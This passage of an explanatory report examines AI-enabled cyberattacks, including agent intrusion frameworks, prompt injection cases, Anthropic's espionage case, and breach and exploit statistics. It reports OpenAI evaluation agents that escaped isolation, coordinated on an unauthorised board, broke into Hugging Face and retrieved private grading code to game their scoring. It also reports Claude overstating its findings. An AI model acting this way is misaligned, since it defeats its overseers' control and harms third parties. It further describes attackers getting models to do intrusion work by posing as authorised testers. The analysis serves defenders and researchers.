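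| Malicious skills | Hostile content found online | It gave criminals a new marketplace | Yes, with any fake download |
| Altered Claude Code settings | Confirmed harm | Its harness started the download | Yes, with a build script |
| Extension for Cursor | Hostile content found online | Nothing beyond a popular name | Yes |

Cline's is the only case in which confirmed harm seems to have depended on an agent following instructions in a stranger's text. The other cases still matter to anyone who uses agents, because each new agent adds extensions, settings files and credentials that attackers can exploit. But they are weak evidence that prompt injection has become a common way to commit crimes.

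Stolen access to models has caused larger documented losses, in thefts that did not require deceiving a model. According to Cornelißen, Google reported LLMjacking cases that cost victims more than $100,000 a day, with total losses of up to $1 million before anyone noticed. In one case, thieves sent more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours. Attackers also exploited a flaw in LiteLLM, which many companies use to manage access to several models, to turn a restricted key into full administrator credentials. But the project's advisory says exploiting the flaw normally requires administrator access, and Google did not explain how the attackers got around this.

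### Why incidents go uncounted

If the forged invoice worked, the manufacturer would probably report invoice fraud. The payment system's log would show a valid request from an authorised account, and the bank would see a normal transfer. To find the cause, an investigator would need the text the model received before it requested the payment. The harness may have deleted or summarised that text by the time the packaging supplier asks about the missing payment.

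Failed attacks are even easier to miss, because an agent that ignores a hostile instruction may not mention it and few people read everything their tools return. Alibaba's prompts became public because one developer looked closely at his error messages.

Public records don't fill the gap. The CVE list catalogues software flaws, not attacks. When a vendor fixes a flaw on its own servers, as Microsoft did with EchoLeak, its customers may never look for signs of an earlier attack. When companies do publish an incident, they often leave out details that would help others find more cases. Google did not say which type of hook the attackers used in the altered settings files, and Cornelißen notes that it published no technical traces that other companies could use to recognise SOMBERMEME.

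Researchers can see mostly text on public websites, so that is what they count. That text includes many harmless pranks and experiments, and it leaves out the private mailboxes and documents where a successful theft would be more likely to start. The short list of confirmed cases is therefore probably incomplete, but that doesn't mean thousands more are hidden. Proofpoint observes that criminals still do well by deceiving people, so few cases may have come to light simply because most attackers have not yet needed to deceive an agent.

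## How attackers use AI agents to carry out intrusions

The attacker who broke into the hypothetical file-transfer server had to find a flaw, write an exploit, search the machine and decide what to copy. An attack framework uses one or more agents to do much of this work. In most documented cases, a person still chose the victims and told the agents what to look for.

### The stages of an intrusion

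Human attackers generally choose the target themselves and use models to study it. Google Threat Intelligence Group reported in May 2026 that attackers were asking models to map the departments and business partners of large companies, with a focus on staff in finance, security and human resources. This helped them write convincing phishing emails to people with useful access. One attacker wanted to know exactly what type of computer a target used, and asked the model to find photographs of the person using it.

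Agents do more of the next step, listing the systems a victim exposes to the internet and probing each one. The FBI's *Threat Overview of ARTEX Autonomous Penetration Testing Framework* (2026) warns that this popular framework is good at finding neglected systems, such as supplier portals, staff apps and old services that are still running. A human attacker with limited time might try only the main website.

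An attacker looking for a flaw can have a model read a program's code or work through lists of known vulnerabilities. Google saw a North Korean group, APT45, send thousands of repetitive prompts to analyse published flaws and check exploits for them. Other attackers experimented with a Claude skill containing more than 85,000 past cases from a Chinese bug-reporting site, so that the model had examples to reason from.

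Google's May report also described the first zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI. The flaw was in a popular tool for managing computers through a web page. It let an attacker who already had a valid password skip the second login check, because the tool's developer had written an exception that contradicted the rule requiring that check. Conventional scanners look for crashes and unsafe handling of input, so they tend to miss such mistakes, whereas a model can compare what the code does with what its author seems to have intended. Google inferred the use of AI partly from the exploit's tutorial-like comments and an invented severity score. Those details are better evidence that a model wrote the script than that it found the flaw. Google thinks its warning to the vendor may have prevented the planned attacks.

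Most attackers don't need a new flaw. An agent can compare a program before and after a patch, work out what the vendor fixed, and draft an n-day exploit, which targets systems that haven't installed the patch. The draft may not work. Otto (2026) reports in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack* that hundreds of supposed exploits appeared after the PHP patches of October 2026, and that most failed. But an agent can test and revise its draft, and Google has seen attackers pair agents such as OpenClaw with deliberately vulnerable practice systems, apparently to do this.

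Stolen credentials can make an exploit unnecessary. Agents try likely passwords against many accounts, search files for keys, and test what each key opens, sometimes in under a second per check. But the people running the agents often supply the most useful material. *AI agents scale and speed up Chinese-linked attacks* (Zorz, 2026) describes an intrusion at a Greek government body in which the operator gave the agent a 2022 copy of the mail server's directory. It contained keys that probably nobody had changed since. The agent used them to forge an administrator's token and read mailboxes, and in one employee's sent mail it found settings for the organisation's private network. The operator and agent got into that network using those settings and a key the operator had, apparently from a 2024 email leak.

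Once inside a network, agents can be very fast. Zorz also reports that the security company Kaspersky investigated a campaign against schools and universities in Africa and Latin America. The attackers used an open-source framework called CyberStrikeAI. They ran the language model on their own server, and it sent commands to a simple, non-AI program on the victim's machine.

| Step | Who did it | Time taken |
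|---|---|---|
| Break in through a database server and look around | People | About a day |
| Wait | – | Two weeks |
| Secure continued access and examine the first machine | Agent | Two minutes |
| Map the network's accounts and machines | Agent | About five hours |
| After a few days, move to other machines, steal more credentials and export a database | Agent | Less than an hour |

The attackers gained control of the administrator accounts for the whole network three to four days after installing the agent. Most of that time was idle, so the human attackers seem to have determined how long the intrusion took.

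In the last stage, the attacker sorts the stolen data. Models can summarise documents in any language and pick out the valuable ones. Cisco Talos' *ARTEX and beyond* (2026) mentions Volta, a password-stealing program whose operators use a model to rank victims. Talos expects future frameworks to find and copy data and then launch ransomware (software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays) without human help. The FBI already lists copying data among the phases that attackers have automated. Neither Talos nor the FBI describes an agent that negotiated a ransom or found a buyer.

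### Open-source attack frameworks

Most of the frameworks in these cases are penetration-testing tools. A penetration tester attacks a company's systems with its permission, to find weaknesses before a criminal does, and the same software works just as well for an attacker without permission.

The best-documented AI agent tool for intrusions is ARTEX, which a developer using the name Autumn-27 published on GitHub in July 2026. The operator enters a target and a goal. A planner agent divides the goal into tasks, and worker agents carry them out with ordinary security tools. All the agents record their findings in a shared graph that shows how machines, accounts and weaknesses are connected. If one route fails, the planner can use the graph to choose another. ARTEX does not include an AI model, so the operator has to connect one.

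Other frameworks divide the work differently. PentAGI displays the whole attack chain to the operator on a web page. HexStrike AI gives existing agents, such as Claude Code, a set of hacking tools through MCP. Operators send Hephaestus instructions through the messaging app Telegram. In May, Google described a suspected Chinese group that used HexStrike together with Strix, a tool that checks whether suspected flaws are real, against a Japanese technology firm and an East Asian security company. A separate memory system recorded what HexStrike had found, so the agent could move from one tool to the next without waiting for an operator.

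ARTEX's developer removed it from GitHub on 8 October, after reports of abuse, but copies and a commercial version remain available. According to the FBI, researchers had found more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels exposed to the internet by early November. Talos found over 700 for PentAGI. These figures don't measure the number of attackers, because some of the panels must belong to legitimate testers and students, and operators who hide their panels aren't counted. Microsoft's *What defenders need to know about ARTEX* (2026) names six hacking groups that have used the framework, including Salt Typhoon and Onyx Sleet, and describes it as speeding up work they already did.

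Attackers don't need the most capable models to carry out these intrusions. *Agentic attackers are ramping up without frontier models* (Vehent, 2026) reports that the attackers who used ARTEX against South Korean financial firms relied mainly on a cheap version of DeepSeek, a Chinese model that anyone can download. The FBI adds that the DeepSeek Flash models raised no observable objection when an operator described the work as penetration testing. Vehent's larger point is that a company such as OpenAI can close the account of a customer who uses its models for hacking, but this control doesn't exist when attackers run a downloaded model on their own machines.

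#### Two hundred targets in eleven days

The security company CrowdStrike got a rare view of ARTEX in use because one operator left tools, target lists and agents' transcripts exposed. Over 11 days from 17 October 2026, a single ARTEX controller targeted more than 200 organisations in at least 14 countries. The targets included foreign ministries, telephone companies and American defence firms. CrowdStrike attributed the campaign to Vapor Panda, a China-linked espionage group.

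The number of victims is much less certain. CrowdStrike confirmed activity after a break-in at nine organisations, and saw attempts to guess passwords or scan for credentials at at least 12 others. *ARTEX at Scale* (Trent, 2026) cites press comments that about 70 percent of the targets showed confirmed or moderately convincing signs of intrusion, which would be some 140 organisations. The higher figure depends on a looser standard of evidence, so nine is the safer count of known break-ins.

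The transcripts show a human operator involved throughout, writing instructions in Chinese at decision points, such as when to plant a backdoor or which passwords to extract. At a pharmaceutical company, the operator told the agents to look for Windows machines that did not run CrowdStrike's monitoring software. The agents then worked at a rate that Trent puts at more than 1,500 commands an hour, against about 40 for a person typing. The intrusion did not necessarily speed up by the same factor, because an agent may issue many useless commands for each one that gets it further. In one intrusion, the planning agents alone read about 1.4 billion tokens, many of which were presumably the same context sent again at each step.

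### Anthropic's espionage case, November 2025

In November 2025, Anthropic disclosed that a group it believed was sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude Code to attack about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies. A small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic estimated that AI had done 80 to 90 percent of the work.

The operators chose the targets and built a framework around Claude Code. They divided each intrusion into small tasks that looked harmless on their own, and told Claude that it was working for a security firm on authorised tests. Claude then mapped systems, looked for flaws, wrote exploits, tried credentials and sorted the stolen data by likely value. People stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, for example to approve moving from examining a system to attacking it.

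Several security specialists were unconvinced by Anthropic's account. Anthropic named no victims and published none of the technical traces, such as network addresses or file fingerprints, that other companies could have used to check its account or search their own systems. Dan Tentler, founder of the security firm Phobos Group, told Ars Technica that he did not believe attackers could get models to follow instructions so reliably when the models so often refused other users' requests or gave them misleading answers. Critics also pointed out that the attackers had used ordinary, freely available hacking tools and had broken into few of their targets.

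The percentage is hard to interpret because an intrusion has no natural unit of work, and a person's decision to attack a particular ministry matters more than hundreds of automated scans. Anthropic reported that Claude had exaggerated its findings and sometimes claimed to have credentials that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

A year later, the general pattern is easier to believe, because CrowdStrike's transcripts and Kaspersky's investigation both describe people who set goals while a model chose and issued the commands. Neither confirms Anthropic's estimate or its account of this particular group. Anthropic stopped the campaign by closing the accounts. Vehent considers this a real success, but one that depended on the attackers being Anthropic's customers.

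### The six-hour credential theft, September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Google reported that an attacker, probably a criminal after money, had used a group of agents to steal thousands of credentials in under six hours. According to SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026), the attacker first broke into an organisation's cloud systems, then built the attack framework there from an AI coding chatbot, a prompt and a set of instructions for the agents. The agents worked from written playbooks on how to scan for targets and collect credentials.

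After that the agents largely ran on their own, fixing failures without an operator. They also switched between network addresses belonging to the organisation the attacker had already broken into, which made the traffic look legitimate.

ITPro reports that the attacker planned, built and ran the campaign within six hours. This probably understates the total effort, because the playbooks were ready in advance and the first break-in had to happen before the framework could run on the stolen systems. How the attacker managed that break-in, and how much of it was automated, is not public. The case does show that one attacker with a coding assistant could put together a working framework within hours, when a software team might once have needed months.

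Google said in the same report that it had not yet seen a fully autonomous attack pipeline used against real targets. A suspected Chinese espionage group had tried to design one with Gemini, but was still trying to build it when Google disabled the group's accounts and other assets.

### exploit_agent, November 2026

That changed with the next quarterly report, on 16 November. Researchers had discovered an exposed server running a system called exploit_agent, which continuously compared the code of popular web applications before and after each patch. When it found a likely flaw, it drafted an exploit and automatically ran it against machines that had not installed the update. It used several language models, some from leading companies and some running locally.

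Riley (2026), in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits*, reports that the server also held victims' data and scripts for guessing passwords and installing webshells, small programs that let an intruder run commands on a web server. Another script removed webshells that rival attackers had left. The victims' data suggested a particular interest in French media, entertainment and education sites.

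There is little evidence about who ran it. A comment in the settings file gave instructions in Russian to enter the access keys "right here, not in the chat". This suggests a Russian speaker, though the phrase also sounds like something a coding assistant would write to its user. Google did not name a group or country.

Otto quotes Google as saying that attackers had managed to "fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". This covers the stages from finding a flaw to using it, but leaves open whether people or agents ran the other scripts, moved through the victims' networks or decided what to steal. Otto's news report goes further than the quotation and describes an attack with no human at any stage of the intrusion. "Discovery" also overstates the task of working out what a vendor has just fixed, which is easier than finding a flaw that nobody knows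 about.

Somebody also had to build the system, supply the access keys and point it at suitable software. Even so, unlike Vapor Panda's campaign, exploit_agent did not need an operator present at the important decisions. A system like this can attack unattended at any hour.

The operation's success is harder to judge. Google did not disclose how many organisations the operator had broken into, according to *Google issues warning on 'era of autonomous attacks'* (Matthews, 2026), and some AI-written exploits failed. The stolen data shows that the operator had real victims, but some of them may have been compromised by the password-guessing scripts rather than the new exploits.

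### Noisy traffic and familiar weaknesses

AI agents tend to try everything, whereas a careful human intruder limits actions that might set off an alarm. The FBI says ARTEX generates a high volume of traffic and leaves many traces. In one case it describes, agents sent more than 500 requests to a website to guess the names of its folders. In another, they listed over 110,000 entries in an organisation's directory of users and machines. Some operators left ARTEX's name, or a shortened form of it, on the folders and cloud roles it created.

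This makes the agents easier to catch if someone is watching and can respond in time. The FBI reports in an alert that security software blocked ARTEX agents when they tried to move to the servers controlling a network's logins. But in the same alert, the FBI describes intrusions that went from first targeting to privileged access in under three hours, so an overnight alarm is of little use if no analyst reads it until morning.

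The attacks on the South Korean firms were quieter. Seven financial institutions disclosed breaches between late September and early October 2026, and the attackers took personal information on about 67,000 people. One weak point was a service for checking the progress of a loan application, which returned a customer's details to anyone who supplied a valid identifier, so the agents worked through identifiers in bulk. Vehent explains that the requests came from dozens of addresses in several countries and that no single one looked unusual. A defender could have detected the attack only by noticing the pattern across requests. The noise an agent makes therefore depends partly on its task, and requesting records from a badly designed service produces far less than exploring an unfamiliar network.

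Almost all of these attacks relied on weaknesses that defenders already knew how to fix. Vehent notes that the ARTEX campaigns used no zero-days, and that security testers have been reporting faults like the one in the loan service for twenty years. Vapor Panda's agents used flaws in a pharmaceutical company's systems to reach a cloud metadata service, the kind of internal address that AgentCorruption exploited, and worked up from there to an administrator's account. In the supply-chain attack that Microsoft attributed to the Chinese-linked group Storm-0940, the agents logged in to customers' systems as a trusted application from the software company ConnectWise. According to the FBI, more than 2,250 customer systems were within reach. John Hultquist, chief analyst at Google's threat intelligence group, told reporters that attackers are mostly "still going after known, unfixed issues", only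 faster and on a larger scale.

The FBI also warns that ARTEX lets people with minimal technical skill carry out complex intrusions. This is plausible, but the best-documented cases are weak evidence for it. Vapor Panda has been active since 2021, and its operator knew which credentials to supply and which monitoring software to avoid. The groups Microsoft named were also experienced. A novice might achieve much less with the same software.

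### Results on simulated networks

Investigators of a real intrusion usually see only part of what happened and seldom learn how often the same method failed elsewhere. In simulated networks, researchers can count failures as well as successes.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. An agent has to complete 32 steps, from examining the network to taking full control of it, which the institute estimates would take a human expert about 20 hours. In results the institute published in April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete all 32 steps, doing so in 3 of 10 attempts. It averaged 22 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16.

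Three successes in ten attempts are consistent with a true success rate anywhere from about 7 to 65 percent. An attacker may not care much where in that range the rate falls, since a framework can run many attempts at once and only one needs to succeed. These results are eight months old, and Anthropic and OpenAI have since released more capable models.

The simulated network was easier to attack than a well-defended one because nobody was defending it and triggering alerts had no consequences for the agent. A model that took over this network might have failed where security software stopped ARTEX. The test is a better guide to attacks on the many small companies that have weak security and nobody on duty.

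### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, without direction from an outside attacker. OpenAI was running the agents in an evaluation of their cybersecurity skills.

OpenAI had meant to isolate the agents from one another. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, investigated and published its findings in August in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026). It found that about 1,200 of the agents had communicated through an unauthorised message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the evaluation was scored, and METR concluded that stealing answer keys was not their main aim.

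In the criminal and espionage cases, people chose victims who had the money or secrets they wanted. Here, the agents targeted Hugging Face because they were trying to do well in a test. Hugging Face had no dispute with anyone involved, and a security team that predicted attacks by asking who might want its data would not have thought of an AI company's evaluation.

OpenAI's agents also found their own way to share information, whereas ARTEX's developer designed its planner, workers and shared record. On 19 July, according to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), five agents built on other agents' work to run commands on OpenAI's research computers. They changed settings for the evaluation and retrieved its private grading code.

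A victim faces some of the same practical problems whoever is responsible. Hugging Face still had to find out what the agents had reached and shut them out. But an intruder like Vapor Panda will start again with new accounts, whereas OpenAI could stop its own agents and had good reason to. OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot". On 16 November California sued the company, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, 2026).

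## How much faster and more numerous attacks have become

Individual cases are a poor guide to how much attacks have grown, because investigators tend to publish the unusual ones. Researchers measure the change by counting breaches and exploited flaws, and by timing the steps of an attack. Three of the most widely quoted sources are the telecoms company Verizon, Google Threat Intelligence Group, and Mandiant, a firm owned by Google that investigates break-ins for victims. Their figures show attackers exploiting more flaws, and doing so sooner, but much of the change came before attackers had capable AI agents.

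### Software flaws as the way in

Verizon's annual Data Breach Investigations Report combines records from police forces, incident-response firms and computer emergency teams around the world. The 2026 edition covers incidents from November 2024 to October 2025, according to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR*. Attackers got in by exploiting a software flaw in 31 percent of breaches, up from 20 percent in the previous edition. The share that started with misused credentials fell from 22 to 13 percent, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Verizon DBIR*. Verizon announced in *Vulnerability exploitation top breach entry point, 2026 industry-wide DBIR finds* (2026) that flaws had overtaken credentials for the first time in the report's 19 years.

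These are shares of all breaches, so the share for flaws could rise simply because other kinds of breach became rarer. Verizon also added a category this year for pretexting, in which an attacker invents a story to get information or access from someone. CPO Magazine's *Verizon 2026 DBIR* estimates that this change lowered the share for credentials by at least a couple of percentage points, but that flaws would still have been well ahead under the old categories.

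Mandiant's *M-Trends 2026 Report* (2026) ranks flaws as the most common way in for the sixth year running. They accounted for 32 percent of the 2025 investigations in which Mandiant could identify how the attacker got in, almost the same as Verizon's 31 percent. But Mandiant counts only the targeted attacks it investigates itself. A small firm that loses data through a guessed password may appear in Verizon's collection, but it's unlikely to hire Mandiant. Verizon's sample therefore probably contains more of the simple break-ins that kept credentials in first place in its ranking for so long.

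A ranking also does not show the size of the lead. In Verizon's previous edition, flaws were only two points behind credentials, so a modest change could have reversed the order. Six years in first place in Mandiant's ranking do not show growth either, because a category can stay first while its share shrinks.

Software flaws were the way in for only 6 percent of the cloud break-ins Mandiant investigated, according to SecurityWeek. The most common method, at 23 percent, was voice phishing, or deceiving someone over the phone. A company that keeps most of its data in cloud services would be wrong to assume that a third of its risk comes from unpatched software.

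### A growing backlog of patches

Verizon also examined how 13,000 organisations dealt with flaws in the Known Exploited Vulnerabilities catalogue. CISA, the US government's cybersecurity agency, keeps this list of flaws that attackers are known to have used. The organisations fully patched 26 percent of these flaws, down from 38 percent a year earlier, and the median time to patch them rose from 32 to 43 days.

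The median of 43 days presumably leaves out flaws that an organisation never finished patching. Only 26 percent were fully patched, so most had no completion date and a median could not be calculated across all of them. If so, 43 days understates the usual delay. The 26 percent figure, however, makes organisations look more negligent than they were. CPO Magazine reports that they had partly fixed another 58 percent and left only 16 percent untouched. A company that had patched every server except one old machine would presumably count as having partly fixed the flaw.

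The median number of catalogue flaws that an organisation had to patch also rose, from 11 to 16, according to IT Brew's *By the numbers*. At the patching rates of 38 percent and 26 percent, that is about four patches in each case. The calculation is rough because it applies an overall percentage to a median, but it suggests that security teams completed about as many patches as before and fell behind because there were more to install. Alex Pinto, the report's lead author, made a similar point when he presented it: "'Patch faster' is not an argument anymore."

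### How an average time-to-exploit can be negative

Time-to-exploit is the time from a patch's release to the first known exploitation of the flaw, and it is negative when exploitation came first. Mandiant and its parent company have published an average for most of the past eight years. The table's figures up to 2022 come from Duo's *Attackers are getting faster at exploiting flaws*, the 2023 figure from Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines*, and the last two from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*.

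| Period | Mean time-to-exploit |
|---|---|
| 2018–2019 | 63 days |
| 2020 to early 2021 | 44 days |
| 2021–2022 | 32 days |
| 2023 | 5 days |
| 2024 | −1 day |
| 2025 (estimate) | −7 days |

A mean of minus seven days can include flaws that attackers exploit long after the patch. Suppose attackers exploit ten flaws in a year, seven of them 5, 15, 20, 30, 35, 45 and 60 days before their patches come out, and the other three 5, 20 and 115 days after. The mean is minus seven days, but everyone had nearly four months to install the patch for the last of these flaws before anyone exploited it.

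If attackers had never used that last flaw, it would drop out of the calculation and the mean would fall to about minus 21 days, even though no attack had come sooner and attackers had used one fewer flaw.

The great majority of flaws are left out of the calculation because nobody is known to have exploited them. Google counted 141 exploited flaws among those disclosed from January to August 2026 (Greig, 2026, *Google*). By late September, CISA had counted more than 67,000 new entries in the CVE list for the year, so roughly one flaw in 500 was known to have been exploited. Attackers will exploit some of the others later, and some exploitation goes unnoticed, but most flaws probably never cause a break-in.

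The measure also records only the first attack anywhere in the world. Spies might use a flaw against a foreign ministry weeks before a patch is released, and criminals might first try it on an ordinary firm's file-transfer server months after the release. The firm could still have prevented that break-in by patching, even though the flaw's time-to-exploit was negative.

Part of the fall since 2018 comes from a larger share of zero-days among exploited flaws. In Mandiant's sample for 2023, 97 of the 138 exploited flaws (70 percent) were zero-days, compared with 62 percent in 2021–2022. This increase pulls the mean down even if attackers take as long as ever to exploit a patched flaw. But it can't explain the earlier fall from 44 to 32 days, when the share of zero-days rose by only one percentage point. Mandiant's researchers concluded that attackers were getting faster, and found that they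 exploited patched flaws sooner in 2023 as well.

The dates of first exploitation are uncertain. CPO Magazine's *Mandiant* explains that victims and vendors often don't publish them, or give only the month or quarter. Attacks can also go undiscovered for some time, so the true average may be even lower.

### Hand-offs between criminal groups

Some criminals specialise in breaking in and leave the ransomware or data theft to another group. The median time between the break-in and the second group gaining access fell from more than eight hours in 2022 to 22 seconds by 2025.

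The main cause was a new business arrangement. The first group used to advertise its access on underground forums and wait for a buyer. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) reports that it now often installs its partner's malware during the break-in. An ordinary script can do this within seconds, so the figure is not evidence that attackers were using AI.

Such hand-offs occurred in only 9 percent of Mandiant's 2025 investigations, up from 4 percent in 2022. The second group doesn't always start immediately, either. Help Net Security describes a 2025 case in which the ransomware group's own operators first acted about 70 minutes after the first infection. A defender who responded to the first alert within an hour could have stopped them.

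The median time that an intruder went undetected, however, rose from 11 days in 2024 to 14 in 2025. The median was 122 days both for espionage and for cases in which North Korean IT workers got jobs under false identities. Mandiant attributes much of the overall increase to these two kinds of intrusion, in which the intruders benefit from staying hidden and have little reason to hurry.

### More exploited flaws in 2026

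Google's counts are more useful for judging the effect of AI because they extend well into 2026. Otto reports that Google counted 22 exploited zero-days in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) gives annual totals of 100 in 2023, 78 in 2024 and 90 in 2025. If "earlier in the year" means January to July, the 2026 total had reached about 99 by the end of August.

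August's total is unlikely to be luck alone. If zero-days occurred independently at a steady rate of 11 a month, a month with 22 or more would happen about once every 440 months. But zero-days aren't independent, because Charrier and colleagues found that some attackers combined three or more flaws to break into a single phone, so one discovery can add several to the count. August is also only one month, and Otto gives no figures for later months.

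Google can count only the zero-days that somebody detects and discloses, so a year will look worse if defenders search harder. Google may also revise its totals as older attacks come to light. The count doesn't measure the number of victims, because a flaw used against one journalist counts the same as a flaw used against thousands of companies.

The broader count, which includes flaws first exploited after a patch, also rose. Google counted 141 exploited flaws in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 in all of 2025, so the monthly rate rose by about two-thirds. But 2025 may have been a fairly quiet year. The monthly rate is up by about half from 2023, when Mandiant counted 138.

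Google attributed the growth in 2026 to attackers quickly turning high-risk flaws into working exploits "rather than a flood of new zero-days". Its totals support this only weakly. Subtracting zero-days from all exploited flaws leaves 37 n-days for 2025 and about 42 for the first eight months of 2026. By this calculation, the monthly rates of n-days and zero-days both rose by around two-thirds, and zero-days still made up about 70 percent of the total. This is only a rough check, because the two sets of figures come from separate Google reports that may count flaws differently.

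In August, Cyber Daily's *AI-driven disclosures are collapsing the window for defenders to patch vulnerabilities* (2026) reported figures from the security company Rapid7. Disclosures of serious flaws had doubled in a year, while the number of newly exploited flaws had risen more slowly, by up to 40 percent.

### Phishing by email and phone

Language models write fluent, personal messages cheaply, so one might expect them to affect phishing first. Verizon reports that fraudulent texts and phone calls succeed 40 percent more often than phishing emails. This figure compares phone-based methods with email and does not measure the effect of AI, because a person may have made the phone call and a model may have written the email.

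To isolate AI's contribution, researchers would need to send phishing messages to three similar groups of employees through the same channel. One group would get messages written by a model, another would get messages written by a skilled person, and the third would get standard bulk phishing as a baseline. Comparing the first two groups would show whether the model was more persuasive than the person. Researchers would also need to compare the cost per message, since a model that was only as persuasive as a person could still let a criminal reach many more people if its messages were cheaper.

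Email phishing fell from 14 percent of Mandiant's break-in cases in 2024 to 6 percent in 2025, while voice phishing rose to 11 percent. These figures do not suggest that AI-written email caused a surge in break-ins in 2025. Kutscher says that attackers turned to phone calls as automatic email filters improved. AI may still have helped callers research their targets, and the number of phishing emails could have risen even as their share of break-ins fell. However, these shares are not enough evidence that AI made phishing more successful.

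### The case for doubting AI's role

In a press release, Verizon credits AI with shortening the time attackers need to exploit known flaws "from months to mere hours", but its data end in October 2025, six months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview and nine months before ARTEX appeared on GitHub. Some attackers were already using AI, as in the Nx theft of August 2025, but the data can't reflect the much wider use that followed.

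Verizon's researchers seem to have been more cautious than its press office. According to CPO Magazine, they thought the rise in exploitation had more to do with patching backlogs than with AI. Help Net Security reports that Verizon blamed the slower patching on the sharp increase in the number of flaws. According to Infosecurity Magazine, Verizon also suggested that attackers might already be using AI to find and exploit more flaws, but the breach data could not establish this.

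The history of time-to-exploit also supports the sceptics. The mean fell by 70 days between 2018 and 2025. It had already fallen by 31 days in the 2021–2022 figures, almost all of which predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022. By 2023 it had fallen by 58 days, more than four-fifths of the total. The models of 2023 could help programmers write code but were far less capable of developing exploits than the models attackers use now.

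Two trends that don't depend on AI could also explain why attacks now come sooner and hit more targets. Charrier and colleagues found that Chinese espionage groups were sharing exploits with one another more widely, and that several groups now often attack the same flaw soon after its disclosure. In 2025, for the first time, Google linked more zero-days to commercial surveillance companies than to traditional state espionage groups. These companies sell ready-made hacking tools to governments, so a government no longer needs its own researchers to use a zero-day.

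Mandiant's investigators traced the vast majority of successful intrusions to human mistakes and failures in how organisations run their systems, and did not regard 2025 as a year in which AI directly caused breaches. This is important evidence because they spent more than 500,000 hours that year examining the break-ins themselves. But an AI agent can also exploit these failures, such as an unpatched server, and an investigator who finds the server may have no way to tell whether a person or a model chose the commands.

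Many of those who publish these figures also profit when people are alarmed by them. Tenable, which sells an exposure-management platform, supplied Verizon with data on exploitation and patching. On the day Verizon published its report, Tenable's *Key findings from the Verizon DBIR 2026* (2026) argued that AI makes exposure management "absolutely essential". Verizon and Google sell security services too. Commercial interest affects which figures companies publicise and how they explain them, though it doesn't make the figures false. Google also sells AI models, so it has reasons both to emphasise the danger and to play down AI's part in it.

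IT Brew reported that generative AI had assisted 32 percent of "exploit-related compromises", but the figure is too unclear to use. It appears alongside information that Anthropic gave Verizon about misuse of Claude, so it may describe banned Claude accounts rather than breaches. If it instead meant a third of the break-ins in Verizon's data that exploited flaws, it would contradict much of the sceptics' case.

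Some sceptics extend the argument to 2026. The security company Brinqa wrote in its August analysis that the discovery of flaws had "exploded all year" but that zero-day exploitation had not followed. Google's count of 22 for that month weakens this claim but doesn't refute it, because the monthly figures can vary so much.

### The evidence from 2026

The sceptics' case is strongest for 2025. The reply depends mainly on later changes, including an abrupt rise in the number of newly disclosed flaws. Greig cites US government figures showing that submissions to the National Vulnerability Database rose by 263 percent between 2020 and 2025, or about 29 percent a year. In the first three months of 2026 they were a third higher than a year earlier, close to the long-term trend. But by August, Google's monthly count of disclosures had risen far above that trend, to 10,740 from 5,045 in January.

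The timing fits the arrival of much more capable models in the spring, but it doesn't prove that AI found the additional flaws. A handful of vendors, including Oracle and the router company Totolink, accounted for many of the disclosures, so changes in how a few companies report flaws could have had a noticeable effect. Even so, Google Threat Intelligence Group's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concluded that AI was "measurably changing" the pace of both discovery and exploitation.

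AI can increase attacks even when defenders use it. In early 2026, an agent from Hacktron AI found a serious flaw in BeyondTrust's software without human direction. Within four days of the flaw's public disclosure, Google saw one group of attackers exploiting it, and within a week five more groups were doing the same. Those attackers may or may not have used AI themselves. Without the agent, they might not have known about the flaw, though a criminal could also have found it first and kept it secret.

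Patching backlogs and AI are harder to separate as causes of break-ins if AI finds flaws faster than organisations can fix them. AI then adds to the backlog, and may contribute to a break-in through an unpatched server even if the intruder never used a model. This could explain little of Verizon's result, because its data end before the surge in disclosures, but it will matter for the next edition.

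Google also suggests that attackers may find it easier to have AI study patches and build n-day exploits than to search for new zero-days. The discovery of exploit_agent in November showed that at least one attacker had automated this process, but it didn't show how many of the 141 exploited flaws involved similar automation.

Anthropic has more direct evidence of how attackers' use of AI is changing. In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) studied 832 accounts that the company banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. They scored each account's risk from 0 to 100 based on who the user seemed to be, how much Claude contributed, and how much harm resulted or could have resulted. The share at medium risk or above rose from 33 percent in the first six months to 56 percent in the second.

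Most of these users wanted help with preparation, such as writing malware, and only 54 of the 832 used Claude to move between machines inside a victim's network. But requests were shifting towards work inside networks. Requests for help listing a victim's accounts rose by 8.9 percent between the two halves of the year, while requests for phishing help fell by 8.6 percent.

Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may have contributed to the rise in risk scores. They also chose accounts with enough detail to classify the activity, so the 832 may not be typical of all the accounts Anthropic banned. A high score means that a case is worrying, not that an attack succeeded. The data also exclude attackers who run downloaded models on their own machines. The study is good evidence that some attackers were using AI for more dangerous work, but it provides little evidence about how many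 additional break-ins resulted.

AI probably explains little of the growth in the 2025 figures and a larger share of the growth in 2026. Nobody can yet reliably estimate the percentage. Investigators would have to record, by the same method every year, whether intruders used AI in each break-in. AI use is hard to detect because intruders' agents often use the same hacking tools that people do.

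## The assumption that attacks cost too much labour to aim at everyone

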